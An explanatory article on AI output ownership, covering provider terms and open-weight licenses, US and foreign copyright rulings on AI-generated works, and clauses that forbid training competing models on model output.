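# Who owns AI model outputs: what provider terms and model licenses grant and forbid

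## What provider terms say about owning output

When a person sends an AI model a request (the input), it returns text, code, images or other content (the output). The companies that offer models (providers) set rules for both in documents that users accept. Most of these documents include a clause on who owns the output, and many also restrict what the owner may do with it. The most contentious restriction is a ban on training competing models.

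A provider can offer a model in two ways. It can host the model on its own computers and let customers use it through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests. Customers accept terms of service or, for the API, separate terms. The provider can also publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so that others can download and run the model themselves. Such a model is called open-weight, and its files come with a license.

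Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. This can cost much less than developing those abilities from scratch, so providers have a commercial reason to care how others use their output.

A provider's terms are a contract, which binds only those who agreed to it. If a ChatGPT user posts an essay from the model on a website and someone else copies it, the user's agreement with OpenAI doesn't help against the copier. The user would need a copyright, which binds everyone and lets its owner sue a stranger who copies the work. OpenAI cannot create that copyright by contract, and US copyright law protects only what a human being created.

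### OpenAI's clause, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, 2026, cover ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services for individuals. Under their ownership clause, the user keeps ownership of the input and owns the output, and OpenAI adds, "We hereby assign to you all our right, title, and interest, if any". OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* repeat this clause for residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI's agreement for API and business customers has almost the same wording, both in the May 2025 version and in a version dated January 2026 that the tracking site ConductAtlas captured in August.

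The first sentence opens with "As between you and OpenAI", so what follows applies only between the user and OpenAI. Suppose the model returns a paragraph that closely copies a newspaper article. Between the user and OpenAI, the user owns that paragraph, but the newspaper never agreed to the terms, so they don't affect its copyright.

OpenAI's terms grant users ownership of output only "to the extent permitted by applicable law". Owning a text, as distinct from the paper or disk that holds it, mostly means owning its copyright. Where the law recognizes no copyright in an output, the words "own the Output" give the user little beyond OpenAI's agreement not to treat the output as its own.

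The second sentence is an assignment, a transfer of rights from one party to another. "Hereby" means the sentence itself transfers the rights, whereas a promise to transfer them later would require further paperwork.

An assignment can transfer only the rights the assigning party holds, and by adding "if any" OpenAI acknowledges that it may hold none. A quitclaim deed works the same way in property law. The signer transfers whatever interest he has in a piece of land without promising that he has one. It is hard to see what interest OpenAI would have in a typical answer, because none of its employees wrote it and a model is not a legal person that can own a copyright and transfer it to the company. The assignment may therefore transfer nothing, without OpenAI breaking any promise. Anthropic was more direct in an earlier version of its commercial terms, where it wrote that it "does not anticipate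 obtaining any rights in Customer Content".

If some country's law gave OpenAI a right in the output, the clause would still transfer that right to the user. Even without such a law, the clause would make it hard for OpenAI to argue in court that it owns the user's text.

### The condition that OpenAI removed

In its earlier terms, dated March 14, 2023, OpenAI (2023) assigned its rights in output to users "Subject to your compliance with these Terms". Those terms did not include the words "if any" or a separate statement that the user owns the output. Users who complied could also sell or publish the output. In its business terms of November 2023, OpenAI (2023) already stated that customers own all output, and the fuller text of OpenAI's *Business Terms* contains the assignment with no condition.

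If a user broke the rules, for example by training a rival chatbot on ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI could have argued under the March 2023 wording that the user had not met the condition for the transfer and had never received its rights in those answers. If OpenAI held copyright in any of the answers, it could then have sued for infringement, including against later recipients who had never accepted its terms. It was unclear how far this argument reached, because OpenAI did not specify whether a later breach could undo the transfer. "Hereby assigns" suggests that the transfer was complete when the answer was generated, while "subject to" suggests a condition that a user might still fail to meet afterward.

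Under the current wording, a user who breaches the terms still owns the output as against OpenAI. OpenAI can still sue for breach of contract and suspend or close the account. The terms now make compliance a condition of access rather than ownership, since users may use the services "Subject to your compliance with these Terms".

The change arguably matters only for outputs in which OpenAI held rights, because if it held none, the old condition withheld nothing.

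### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective October 8, 2025, still assign the company's interest in outputs, "if any", to the user on the condition that the user complies with the terms. They do not separately state that the user owns the outputs. Anthropic could therefore argue that an individual who breaches the terms is not entitled to the assignment, an argument OpenAI gave up in 2023.

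A business customer has a stronger claim to its outputs. In Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, Anthropic agrees that the customer owns its outputs and disclaims any rights it receives in them. Neither statement depends on the customer's compliance with the terms, but the assignment of rights that follows does. A customer in breach could argue that Anthropic had already disclaimed any rights the assignment failed to transfer. It is uncertain how a court would read these provisions together.

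Google promises not to claim ownership of output, but it does not assign ownership to users. The general terms of service that Google (2026) put into effect on July 30 include this promise about original content that users generate: "Google won't claim ownership over that content." According to 9to5Google's *Google updates Terms of Service for 2024* (2024), Google added the promise to its main terms that year and gave the example of a poem by its Gemini model, which a user could publish in a book without a license from Google. Google makes the same promise to developers in its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026).

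If Google did hold a right in an output, this promise would not transfer it to the user. The user would have only Google's word that it will not claim ownership. That is probably enough for the poet, but a company selling its software business may want more, because buyers often ask for a chain of title, the documents that trace each right from its first holder to the seller. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2023), since superseded, also limited Google's disclaimer of ownership to generated output that contained no pre-existing Google intellectual property.

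Under the *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to Google's open-weight Gemma models before Gemma 4, "Google claims no rights in Outputs you generate using Gemma." This covers all rights, while Google's promise for its hosted services covers only ownership. If a user breaches the agreement, Google can terminate it and the user must then delete the model, but the section on outputs remains in force.

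Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) has no clause on who owns output. Users own the derivative works and modifications they make of the "Llama Materials", a term that covers the model and its documentation. Elsewhere, the license lists "outputs or results" separately from these materials, which suggests that an output is not a derivative work of the model. The license also mentions outputs in a naming rule for models trained on them, in the warranty disclaimer, and in a clause that ends the license of any user who sues anyone alleging that Llama 3.2 or its outputs infringe the user's rights. Because Meta neither reserves nor gives up rights in output, ownership depends on general law.

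| Terms or license | Provider's own rights in output | Tied to the user's compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | Assigns them, "if any" | No |
| OpenAI, API and business | Assigns them, "if any" | No |
| Anthropic, consumer | Assigns them, "if any" | Yes |
| Anthropic, commercial | Disclaims them, and assigns them "if any" | Assignment only |
| Google, hosted services | Promises not to claim ownership | No |
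| Google, Gemma | Disclaims them | No |
| Meta, Llama 3.2 | Silent | Does not arise |

### What the user does not get

Ownership under these clauses is not exclusive. Two people who ask a model the same question may get the same answer. In 2023, OpenAI gave the example of users who ask what color the sky is and are told it is blue. Its current terms omit the example but keep the rule, and they exclude other users' output from the assignment. Google reserves the right to generate the same or similar content for others. A company that uses a model to write its slogan therefore has no claim under these terms if a competitor receives the same one.

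Some output falls outside the assignment. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, exclude the audio of ChatGPT's voice conversations, which users may not use commercially or distribute as a standalone recording. When ChatGPT retrieves material from a third-party app, neither the user nor OpenAI owns that material. Generated code may be subject to other people's licenses, including open-source ones. Google makes similar exceptions for developers who connect Gemini to its other products. For example, Google and its content providers keep all rights in Google Maps data that appears in an answer.

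The clause also doesn't protect a user against claims that the output copies someone else's work. Providers offer some paying customers an indemnity, a promise to cover the cost of such claims. OpenAI indemnifies API and ChatGPT Enterprise customers against infringement claims over their use of output, and Anthropic does the same for paid use under its commercial terms. Google Cloud has announced similar coverage for output generated by certain business products. OpenAI's consumer terms, however, contain no such promise, and under Anthropic's consumer terms the user indemnifies the company.

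OpenAI's and Anthropic's indemnities have wide exclusions. Neither covers trademark claims over output used in trade, claims where the customer should have known that the output infringed, or claims that arise from the customer's changes to the output. Substantial human editing is one way to acquire a copyright in the result, but the customer can lose the indemnity by doing it.

Providers may also keep using output that their users own. OpenAI may use individuals' input and output to develop its services, though they can opt out of model training. Anthropic trains on consumers' inputs and outputs unless they opt out, and even then it uses conversations that were flagged in its safety review or that users gave feedback on. For business customers, OpenAI does not use their content to improve its services unless they explicitly agree, and Anthropic may not train models on it.

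Google uses prompts and responses from the free Gemini API service to improve its products, and human reviewers may read them. It does not use those from the paid service for that purpose. The paid-service rule also covers free use by developers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Developers who accept the terms grant Google any license the law requires for its use of responses from the free service. People who run Gemma or Llama on their own computers do not have to send the output to Google or Meta.

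## Whether AI output is protected by copyright

US copyright protects only works with a human author, a rule called the human authorship requirement. A federal appeals court has applied the rule to a picture whose owner named a machine as the author. Courts have not settled whether a person who writes hundreds of prompts is the author of the result.

### A machine as the only author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system he called the Creativity Machine, which generated a picture titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He applied to register the picture with the US Copyright Office, listing the machine as sole author and himself as owner, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). A copyright exists without registration, but the owner of a US work generally has to apply for registration before suing a copier. The Office refused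 Thaler's application because no human had made the picture, and a federal district court upheld the refusal.

In March 2025 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit agreed, after considering what the Copyright Act assumes about authors. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in another case, lists several of the provisions the court considered. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. After an author dies, a surviving spouse, children or grandchildren can exercise certain rights. Applicants must give the author's nationality or domicile. These rules make little sense for a machine, so the court read the Act as "making humanity a necessary condition for authorship", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

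Thaler also argued that the picture was a work made for hire, a category in which the law treats an employer as the author of an employee's work. The court rejected this argument because even a work made for hire must start with a human author.

Thaler's own account of the picture limits how far the ruling applies. He had told the Copyright Office that the machine made the picture "without any creative contribution from a human actor", according to *DC Circuit Affirms AI Cannot Be Author Under Copyright Act*, by the law firm Reed Smith. He later argued that he was the author because he had created the machine, but the court held that he had waived that argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025). The judges therefore did not decide whether a person who builds a model and uses it can be the author of its output.

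The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case on March 2, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). The judgment against him stands, but the refusal is not a ruling on who was right. It doesn't bind other appeals courts to the D.C. Circuit's reading, although those that have considered works attributed to animals, nature or divine beings also required a human author. It also doesn't settle whether output is protected when a user claims a creative part in it, since Thaler had told the Copyright Office that no human had a creative part in his.

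### Why the Copyright Office considers prompts insufficient

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not make a user the author of the output.

The Copyright Office's argument starts from the rule that copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. Courts have applied this rule to people who give instructions to others. In one case, a woman told programmers what her company's software should do but wrote none of the code, and the court held that she was not an author. In another, a man gave a printer a set of maps with detailed directions for combining them. The court held that he could be an author because the printer's work was "rote or mechanical transcription". The Office considers someone who prompts an AI to be more like the woman than the man.

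To show why, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also specified the weather, the lighting and "highly detailed wood". Gemini produced the cat and the pipe but left out the wood. It also filled in the cat's breed, coloring and pose, which the prompt had not specified, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

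The Copyright Office's view is that revising a prompt many times does not make the output copyrightable. It compares this to rolling dice again until a good result comes up. The effort is irrelevant because the Supreme Court held in 1991 that copyright depends on originality rather than hard work.

The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag disagreed in their advice to the US Copyright Office. They argued that a person should count as the author of an output if their instructions are detailed enough for it to reflect their original conception. The Office accepted that a detailed prompt can contain expression, but replied that the user does not control what the model does with the prompt. It said it might reach a different conclusion if later systems gave users more control.

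The Office's argument seems stronger for pictures than for text. A written description of a picture always leaves most of its details unspecified, but a prompt for a letter can include whole sentences that the model then repeats.

Those sentences would still belong to the user, because the U.S. Copyright Office accepts that copyright covers a person's own work where it remains perceptible in the output. The Office applied this rule to Kris Kashtanova, an artist who gave an AI system a hand-drawn illustration and asked for a photorealistic version. The registration covers the parts of the drawing that are still visible, but not the realistic lips, rosebuds and lighting that the system added.

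Selecting and arranging AI material can also qualify. Kashtanova had earlier made a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, with pictures from the image generator Midjourney. The Office registered the text and the arrangement of words and pictures on each page, but not the pictures themselves. It generally won't register an arrangement of only two or three elements.

If a person edits AI output creatively enough, copyright covers the edits but not the AI-generated material. Some tools let a user mark one region of a picture and regenerate only that part, and the U.S. Copyright Office accepts that such choices may qualify for protection, depending on the case.

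Applicants must disclose AI material that makes up more than a trivial part of the work and exclude it from their claim. By January 2026 the Office had registered thousands of works created using AI.

### Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen, an artist, is asking a federal court in Colorado to overturn the Office's refusal to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. The picture, which he made with Midjourney in 2022, won a state art competition. By his account, he entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney returned four pictures each time. He picked one, had Midjourney generate variations on it, and chose among those. Then he corrected details in Photoshop and enlarged the result. The Office was willing to consider registering his own changes if he excluded the Midjourney picture from his claim, but he wanted to register the whole work.

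In his August 2025 motion, Allen compared Midjourney to "another revolutionary creative tool, the camera" (quoted in *Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Supreme Court accepted in 1884, in a case about a studio portrait by Napoleon Sarony, that the photographer is the author of a photograph even though a camera forms the image. Allen also argued that chance does not rule out authorship, relying on a 1951 appeals court opinion which suggested that an engraver whose hand slips at a clap of thunder may adopt the accidental result as his own.

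The U.S. Copyright Office answered in January 2026. It agreed that an author may use a machine, but pointed out that Sarony had posed his subject, chosen the costume and arranged the light. Allen's description of his prompts mentions things like the subject, tone, style and use of color. In the Office's view, these are ideas, and Midjourney determined how they were expressed. The Office cited an example where the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve different pitchers. It also cited Midjourney's warning that a request for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake.

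The Office responded to the argument about chance by saying that the engraver would be adopting the result of his own slip, while Allen wanted to adopt expression that came from a machine. It compared Allen to a collector who commissions a painting and rejects several attempts before accepting one.

The comparison with photography is harder to dismiss for casual snapshots. In 1921 Judge Learned Hand wrote that "no photograph, however simple," is free of its author's personal influence, and a tourist who points a phone at a cathedral makes far fewer choices than Sarony did. The Office's best answer is that a photographer's choices of angle, framing and moment directly determine how the subject appears in the picture. Whether Allen's choices did the same depends on his prompts. He said that disclosing them could be like "explaining a magic trick" and refused to show them to the Office.

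Law360's page tracking *Allen v. Perlmutter* listed no ruling in June 2026, and the press had reported none by early December. A decision may also be narrower than either side would like, because the court is reviewing whether the Copyright Office acted lawfully on the record before it. The Office argues that even if Allen wins, the court could only return the application for reconsideration. The Office also noted that the case does not concern models released since early 2025, which let users edit a picture step by step in plain English.

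### The user, the programmer or nobody

*Authors and Machines* (2019), by Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, argues that an author must both conceive a work and execute it, and that a machine only carries out what people have set it to do. On this view, the author of a machine's output may be the user or the programmer, depending on who did enough of both. Sometimes neither did, and the work has no author.

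Programmers have a weak claim to the output of a general-purpose model. The people who trained ChatGPT had no particular essay in mind, so it is hard to say they conceived the one a user later requests. If a court accepted their claim, OpenAI would probably hold the copyright as their employer. OpenAI assigns its rights in the output, "if any", to the user, so the user would then receive something of value.

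The user conceives something but, in the U.S. Copyright Office's view, does not execute it. Ginsburg and Budiardjo also reject the idea that a user can become the author merely by choosing a finished output. They warn that this would give people "rights in ideas", a point the Office noted with approval. Law professor Daniel Gervais gave the Office the example of a customer who wants a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery. The customer did not paint the picture, despite having the idea before finding it.

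### Other countries

UK law protects some works that have no human author. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who makes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Protection lasts 50 years from when the work is made. It is unclear whether that person would be the user who wrote the prompt or the company that built the model. The UK Intellectual Property Office reviewed the provision in 2021 and 2022 and found no case that applied it to AI. It kept the provision, and in December 2024 the government opened another consultation that covered it. Hong Kong, India and New Zealand have similar provisions.

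Chinese law requires a human author, but in *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court held that a man was the author of an image he had made with the model Stable Diffusion. He had used more than 150 prompts and then adjusted the result, and the court found that these choices reflected his personal expression. The ruling does not bind other Chinese courts, and a court in Zhangjiagang, Jiangsu province, later denied protection to Midjourney pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair because the user had not shown enough creative input.

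Repeated prompting can count for more in Asia than at the US Copyright Office. Japanese government guidelines list the number of attempts among the factors to weigh, along with the content of the prompts, the user's selection and any later changes.

Most EU member states told the Council in 2024 that AI output may qualify for copyright only if the human input was significant. A judge in Genoa appears to have applied a similar standard in November 2026, according to *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026). The creators of "Italian Brainrot", a set of AI-generated meme characters, had tried to stop a line of trading cards. The judge held that their ChatGPT session of six prompts over 15 minutes did not prove that they were the authors.

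### A manual and its copier

Suppose a US firm sells a coffee machine. It gives a model the machine's technical specifications, asks for a 40-page manual, and publishes the result unchanged. A rival with a similar machine then copies the manual word for word.

In the Copyright Office's view, the firm has no copyright in the text. The provider's terms do not bind the rival. The specifications also give the firm little protection, because copyright does not protect facts. If the firm took its own photographs for the manual, it can act against anyone who copies them. It may also have a trademark claim if the rival left the firm's brand name in the text.

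Now suppose a technical writer at the firm rewrites the draft's safety chapter, adds a section on cleaning, draws new diagrams and reorganizes the chapters around common faults. The firm can claim copyright in her new text, her diagrams and, if it is creative enough, her arrangement of the chapters. It would have to exclude the remaining AI text when it registers the manual.

A rival that copies the whole edited manual now infringes, because it has taken the writer's work along with the model's. If the rival copies only a troubleshooting table she left untouched, the firm again has no claim. The firm would also need to show which parts she wrote, so it should keep the model's draft. Correcting typos and swapping a few words would probably not be creative enough to give the firm a copyright.

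In the UK, the firm might be able to sue even over the unedited manual if a court found that the firm had made the arrangements necessary to create it.

### Software and the claim that AI output "has no copyright"

The claim that AI output has no copyright is a common simplification of the law. Andres Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, describes social media users who cite it when they announce that they will copy AI-made videos and songs. He thinks many of the characters in such works would qualify for copyright, because their creators designed them by traditional methods and used AI only to animate them.

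Guadamuz mainly uses software to test the idea that AI output has no copyright. Google reported in 2026 that AI generates 75% of its new code, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman put his company's share at roughly 80%. If AI output had no copyright, much of the newest code at some of the world's most valuable companies would be free for anyone to copy. Guadamuz sees three possibilities: a large amount of software is unprotected, the law will have to change, or existing law can already protect it. He also points out that the best-known refusals of protection all come from the United States.

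A programmer may accept a generated function as it stands, rewrite half of it, or decide how hundreds of functions fit together. The percentages do not measure how much people contributed, and the size of the software industry is not evidence that its code has copyright. Under the Office's approach, a large program can have copyright as a whole even if many of its parts do not. That would help a company if someone copied its entire program, but not if they copied only a single generated file.

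Companies that keep their code secret can also rely on trade secret law and contracts. Open-source projects are more exposed, because they publish their code and use copyright to enforce their license conditions. If a file has no human author, someone who copies only that file may be free to ignore those conditions.

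## Bans on using output to train other models

A provider can let customers own an output and still forbid them to train a model on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do this for their hosted models. Meta's Llama license had a similar ban until July 2024. Google allows training on output from its earlier Gemma models, but extends the Gemma license to some of the resulting models.

### Hosted models

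The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for API and business customers forbids them to use output to develop AI models "that compete with OpenAI's products and services", but doesn't define "compete". A general-purpose chatbot clearly competes, but narrower models are harder to judge because OpenAI sells so many products. The version in force since January 1, 2026 covers ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to ConductAtlas (2026), so even a small model that answers doctors' questions might count as a competitor.

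The May 2025 agreement has two exceptions. Customers may use output to train models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as they don't distribute these models or offer them commercially to others. A filter that sorts a company's own email would qualify. Customers may also use output to fine-tune (train further) the models that OpenAI offers for that purpose. For example, a customer could train a cheap OpenAI model on the answers of an expensive one, and would then keep paying OpenAI to run it.

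The limit on distribution applies only to the exception for classifiers. A customer who publishes a classifier loses that exception, but OpenAI would still have to show that the classifier competes with its products. The exception also suggests that OpenAI thinks a model can compete without being released, since otherwise in-house classifiers would not need an exception. A company that trains an in-house chatbot on OpenAI's output to save on API fees is therefore taking a risk.

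OpenAI's consumer terms ban using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", without these exceptions. They also ban extracting output automatically, so collecting ChatGPT's answers with a script breaches the terms regardless of how the answers are used.

Anthropic forbids commercial customers to "access the Services to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing models. A rival coding assistant could also breach the ban, even if it ran on another company's model. But the ban depends on why the customer used the service. A company that had Claude answer support questions for a year, and only then decided to train a rival chatbot on the saved answers, could argue that it never accessed Claude for that purpose. The same argument would fail against OpenAI, whose ban covers the use of the output itself.

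Under the Gemini API terms, developers may not use Google's services to develop competing models or try to "extract or replicate" the underlying models. The second ban might cover distillation too. Developers also may not train any model, competing or not, on answers that Gemini bases on Google Search results, and the same goes for Google Maps data.

Google's general terms of service contain a broader ban. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Conduct and Acceptable Use* quotes them as prohibiting people from using AI-generated content "to develop machine learning models or related AI technology", with no mention of competition. Read literally, this would forbid a student from training a spam filter on answers from the Gemini app. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) had a similarly broad ban.

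Customers who get a model through another company may face different rules. Databricks, which offers Google's models on its data platform, forbids customers from using output to create or improve models "similar to a Google Model" or to replace a Google model. The ban on replacement rules out a common reason for distillation, which is to get the same work done more cheaply.

The terms are less clear on whether a customer can close its account and then train on output it has saved. OpenAI's older business terms kept in force any provision that by its nature was meant to survive termination. The May 2025 agreement instead lists the sections that survive, without including the section that contains the training ban. OpenAI could argue that termination does not affect obligations that have already accrued. Anthropic's list also omits its ban but adds any provision that "must survive to fulfill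 its essential purpose".

### Llama's ban and its replacement

Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 under a license that forbade using the model or its output to improve "any other large language model". The Llama 3 license, released in April 2024, kept the ban, with an exception for improving Llama 3 and models derived from it.

This ban applied whether or not the other model competed with Meta, but it covered only language models. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* describes it more broadly, as a restriction on training another AI model, "LLM or otherwise". But users agreed only to the license. A court might consult the FAQ to learn what Meta intended, but courts often read unclear wording against the party that drafted it.

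Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 on July 23, 2024. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, a line-by-line comparison by the lawyer Kyle Mitchell, shows the change. Meta presented it as a way to encourage distillation and the use of synthetic data (training data that a model generates). In *Introducing Llama 3.1*, the software developer Simon Willison welcomed the change and noted that researchers had "mostly been ignoring this restriction".

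Under the newer licenses, anyone who uses Llama's output to create, train or improve an AI model must put "Llama" at the start of that model's name, but only if they distribute it. A separate duty to display the words "Built with Llama" applies to products that contain Llama. Meta explains that a model trained only on a synthetic dataset from Llama doesn't need this label, because it may not incorporate Llama.

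Meta's largest rivals cannot rely on this permission. The Llama 3.2 license requires a company to ask Meta for a separate license if its products had more than 700 million monthly users just before the model's release, and Meta may refuse.

### Gemma's "Model Derivatives"

Google's terms for Gemma models before Gemma 4 contain no ban on training competing models. Google claims no rights in the output, but it defines "Model Derivatives" to include any model made by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights or output "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma". The definition expressly includes models trained in this way on synthetic data that Gemma generated, but excludes the output itself.

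A developer who distributes a Model Derivative must give recipients a copy of Google's terms and bind them to the use restrictions in those terms, which include a policy on prohibited uses. Offering the model through an API counts as distribution. The use restrictions also apply to developers who don't distribute the model. A developer who loses the license over a breach must delete the Model Derivatives along with Gemma, which could mean deleting a model that contains none of Gemma's weights.

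Google dropped this system for Gemma 4. On April 2, 2026, it announced in *Gemma 4*, a post on its open-source blog, that these were the first Gemma models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license. In the launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, it described the new license as a response to feedback.

Apache 2.0, the license for Gemma 4, has no prohibited-use policy and no rule about models trained on output. Developers who distribute Gemma 4 must include the license, keep the notices and mark the files they changed. Those duties apply to copies and modified versions of Gemma 4, not to a separate model trained on its answers. Earlier Gemma models remain under the old terms.

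### One dataset under each document

Suppose a team uses a model to generate 50,000 question-and-answer pairs about customer support, then trains a small model on them. The small model might be a general support chatbot that the team sells, or a classifier used only inside the company to sort its own support tickets.

| Source of the pairs | Chatbot for sale | In-house classifier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, API and business (May 2025) | Forbidden if it competes | Allowed by the exception |
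| Anthropic, commercial | Forbidden if it competes | Probably allowed |
| Google, Gemini API | Forbidden if it competes | Probably allowed, unless the pairs use Search or Maps results |
| Google models through Databricks | Forbidden | Forbidden if it replaces a Google model |
| Llama 3 | Forbidden if it is a large language model | Allowed, unless it is a large language model |
| Llama 3.1 and later | Allowed if the name starts with "Llama" | Allowed |
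| Gemma before Gemma 4 | Allowed, but Google's terms cover the chatbot if it is a Model Derivative | Allowed, probably outside Google's terms |
| Gemma 4 | Allowed | Allowed |

For the hosted models, whether the team may train its chatbot on the output depends on whether the chatbot competes with the provider. All three providers sell general-purpose models that businesses can use for customer support, so a customer who buys the team's chatbot may have less reason to pay for a provider's model. The team might argue that a small model for support questions doesn't compete with GPT or Gemini, but it would have a better argument if its model did something the provider didn't offer.

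The Llama 3 license does not define "large language model", so if the team built its classifier by fine-tuning a small language model, Meta could argue that the team had improved another large language model. The team could reply that its model was neither large nor used to generate language.

With an older Gemma model, the outcome depends on the team's purpose. If the team wanted the chatbot to answer as Gemma would, the chatbot is a Model Derivative, and the team must include Google's use restrictions in its customer contracts. A ticket classifier is less likely to count as a Model Derivative, although Google could argue that a classifier trained to sort tickets as Gemma does performs similarly to Gemma at that task.

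### When a stranger trains on the pairs

Suppose the team posts the pairs online, and a stranger downloads them and trains a competing chatbot. The answers came from OpenAI's API, but the stranger never accepted OpenAI's terms, so OpenAI cannot sue him for breaking them. Lawyers call this limit on contracts privity. OpenAI also assigned any rights it held in the pairs to the team, so it has no copyright to enforce against the stranger.

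The result might be the same even if the stranger were an OpenAI customer. The May 2025 agreement defines output as what the services return in response to input from the customer bound by the agreement and that customer's users. Answers returned to another customer arguably fall outside this definition, and therefore outside the ban.

OpenAI could try to sue the team instead, but the team may not have broken the training ban if it only posted the pairs and trained nothing on them. Anthropic also forbids supporting another party's attempt to do what its terms prohibit, but the terms prohibit accessing its services to build a competitor, and the stranger never accessed them. Anthropic would have a better claim if the team had collected the pairs at the stranger's request. Databricks has a stricter rule that forbids customers from allowing anyone else to use output for the forbidden purposes.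 A team that posts pairs from a Google model for everyone to download may well breach that rule.

The team could repeat the provider's ban in its dataset's license, which would bind people who accepted the license. The ban would bind others only to the extent that the team had copyright in the pairs, perhaps because its staff had written the questions.

Open-weight licenses have the same gap. If the pairs came from Llama 3.1, Meta's naming rule does not bind a stranger who has only seen the text. If they came from an older Gemma model, the stranger's chatbot might fit Google's definition of a Model Derivative. Under Google's terms, anyone who uses a Model Derivative accepts them, so Google would have to argue that the stranger agreed to its terms by running his own chatbot.

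### Copyright in weights

An open-weight license may apply to more people when the model itself is passed on. Suppose the team gives the stranger a copy of Llama 3's weights instead of the pairs. If copyright protects the weights, he needs permission to copy them, which Meta gives only through its license. Copying them without a license would infringe Meta's copyright, even if he never agreed to anything. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, he needs no permission, and Meta would have to show that he accepted its license as a contract.

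Even if copyright protects the weights, breaking a license term is not always infringement. Some terms are conditions that limit the permission itself, and a user who violates one may lose that permission and become an infringer. Other terms are only promises, and breaking one leads to a contract claim against whoever made it. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about software that played World of Warcraft automatically, a federal appeals court treated the game's ban on such software as a promise. It held that violating a license term is infringement only if the term is a condition and the violation involves a right that copyright reserves to its owner, such as copying.

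Training another model on Llama 3's answers does not copy Llama's weights. Under this approach, Meta's old training ban was probably a promise, so breaking it would not by itself have been copyright infringement. Meta could have had a stronger infringement claim against someone who distributed the weights without the required license text, because distribution is one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights.

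It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all. The argument against protection is that a training algorithm sets the numbers, often billions of them, and no human chooses any. Meta could respond that its engineers made creative choices about the model's design and training data. Copyright does protect compiled programs, which a machine also produces, but a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote. Weights are not a translation of anything the engineers wrote, and the engineers' creative choices are hard to identify in the numbers. The argument against copyright therefore seems stronger, at least in the United States.

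### Reasons for the bans, and objections

Providers defend the bans partly on grounds of cost. Developing a leading model takes expensive hardware, skilled staff and many failed experiments, but buying its answers is cheap. At $10 per million tokens (a token is usually a word or part of one), 50,000 answers of 500 tokens each would cost $250. If rivals were allowed to copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, its developer would find it harder to recover the investment.

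A team with 50,000 answers still needs a base model to train, and a dataset about customer support won't teach that model advanced mathematics. The cost argument is more convincing when applied to rivals that collect far more answers, across many subjects.

Safety is the other main reason for these bans. Some of a hosted model's safeguards, such as filters and account monitoring, run on the provider's computers and do not appear in the model's answers. The model may also have learned to refuse dangerous requests, but a copy trained on its answers won't necessarily learn this if the dataset contains no refusals. The copy could then have some of the original's abilities without its safeguards.

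The wording of the bans fits the commercial reason better than the safety one. OpenAI's ban covers a competing model even if it has excellent safeguards, but not an unsafe model that doesn't compete. Meta and Google also publish weights that users can retrain to remove refusals. Providers can reply that other clauses deal with harmful uses, and that the risk is greatest when someone copies a highly capable model. Google lifted the restrictions for Gemma 4, whose largest version has 31 billion weights, but kept the ban for Gemini. This is consistent with the providers' reply, but equally consistent with Google protecting its most valuable product.

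Critics also call the bans hypocritical, because providers trained their models on other people's text, often without asking. Providers can answer that their customers agreed to a contract, while providers had no contract with most of the authors whose work they used. Many websites, however, had terms against automated copying. Providers can also argue that a language model does not replace the books and articles it learned from, whereas a distilled model may directly replace the original. Many authors and publishers dispute this, because readers who get an answer from a chatbot may never visit the page it came from.

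The charge of hypocrisy is strongest when a provider calls distillation theft. A provider can consistently say that anyone may learn from published text and that its own customers must follow the terms they accepted. It is much harder to defend training on authors' work without permission while accusing someone who never accepted those terms of theft for training on a model's published answers.

The bans may also hinder research. Safety researchers might train a classifier on a model's output to detect harmful text, or train a small model to imitate a larger one's bad behavior to study it. Many such projects do not compete with the provider, but researchers often publish the trained model's weights, and OpenAI's exception does not cover classifiers they share. A university lawyer who cannot tell whether a model competes with the provider may advise against releasing it.

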